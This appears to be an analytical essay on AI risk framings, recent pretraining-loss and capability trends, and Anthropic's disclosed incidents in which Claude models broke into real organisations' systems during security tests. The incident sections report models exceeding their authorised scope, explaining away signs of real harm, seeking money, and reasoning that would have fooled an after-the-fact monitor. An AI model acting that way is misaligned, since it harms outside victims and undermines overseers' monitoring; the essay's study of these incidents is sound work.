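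Two of their supporting claims are weak. They warn that attention to distant dangers takes resources away from present ones, but Häggström cites two early studies that suggest otherwise. In one, concern about ordinary harms from AI grew during 2023, when existential risk was constantly in the news. In the other, people who had read about existential risk became more willing to support action on present harms. They also name the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but his 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas of his enemies.

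### Is progress slowing?

A slowdown is the condition that Bareis and colleagues come closest to naming. They rely on Thorstad, who argued that chips are improving more slowly and each new discovery takes more research than the last, so the rapid growth that an intelligence explosion requires is unlikely. This position still looked reasonable two months after they finished revising their paper, but it is much harder to defend now.

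*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text after their initial training, measured by perplexity. A model that considers four next words equally likely has a perplexity of four, and lower is better. Researchers plot the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

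In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation: OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, and then two years of research improved the models all at once. An example with invented figures shows that this could work. Suppose research would normally lower the loss by 0.044 a year, but none of it reached the models between early 2024 and early 2026. The average over the four years would then be 0.022, as in the data. Once the problem was solved, the delayed research would lower the loss by 0.088, and nine months of normal progress would lower it by another 0.033, for a total of 0.121. Nine months at the measured rate of 0.156 a year gives 0.117. A temporary catch-up therefore fits the data about as well as a lasting acceleration does, and another year of data should distinguish the two.

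The acceleration appears in some other measures but not all. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration in three of four measures of what models can do, starting around the time developers began training them to reason at length. The fourth rose in a straight line. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of ability show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use a long stretch of their own output. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) added Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time.

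None of these measures shows progress slowing down. A straight-line trend undermines an argument that depends on a slowdown, though it doesn't establish an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's bottlenecks may be real without slowing progress, because companies have so far overcome them by spending more. This supports the reviewers' complaint that authors should discuss money and chips. If the reviewers had done so themselves, they would have found a reason to expect faster progress.

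Pachocki published the figures because he wants AI companies to use them to slow development. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss, which is measured before the later training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write programs. The proposal responds to a rationalist worry with something like a speed limit, but the companies would impose it on themselves. The Norwegian data agreements of the 1970s instead gave rights to employees, the other party to the negotiations.

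### One event, two explanations

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet. The incidents are a small but unusually well-documented test of the two framings.

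At first Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation it gave more weight to the models' own conduct. It found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm to finish a task. In the most serious case, the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong signs that they were real. Researchers then reran the episode from various points and made the signs clearer. The model became more willing to admit that it might be doing real harm, but it mostly continued, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

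This is close to what the goal-centred account predicts. The designers had conceived a harmless task, but the model pursued it by harmful means, which required neither malice nor self-interest. It even looked for money to pay for something it needed along the way, a very modest form of resource acquisition.

But the account also predicts things that did not happen. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt by the models to hide their actions and no cooperation between them. In some cases a model tried to abandon the exercise, which an agent bent on its goal would be unlikely to do. The models had also been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for an attack.

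An organisational account begins with the connection, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. That company had built all four tests, and the instructions didn't state which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that its public models carry, as is usual in such tests, and its first search of the records missed one of the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. TechSpot quotes Anthropic as saying that there was a "failure of operational security" and that the models were not "perfectly aligned".

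Both accounts are right in the sense that removing either cause would have prevented the harm. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests and accidentally connects one in a thousand to the internet, so ten models reach real systems. In a simulated version of the worst case, Anthropic found that the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. At those rates, the company would have about eight harmful incidents with the older model and three with a newer one. Halving the connection errors would cut the older model's incidents to about four, so potential victims benefit whichever rate the company reduces.

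The multiplication works only if the two causes are independent, and one result suggests that they may not be. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the incidents. Programs that block dangerous actions as they happen did well. But a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The fault in the model would then have disabled part of the organisation's protection against it. The more persuasive models become, the less sense it makes to treat the barriers as separate from the model, and the rationalists have understood this better than the assessors.

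A separate incident is harder to explain on the organisational account. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had connected it on purpose, so there was no misconfiguration. One can still say that people decided to give the model internet access, but people will give such systems access all the time, because an agent without it can't do much useful work.

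The investigators of the Überlingen collision did not need the airlines' consent, whereas the independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents depends on an agreement that Anthropic has signed with METR. The agreement gives METR access to records and staff. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to any extension.
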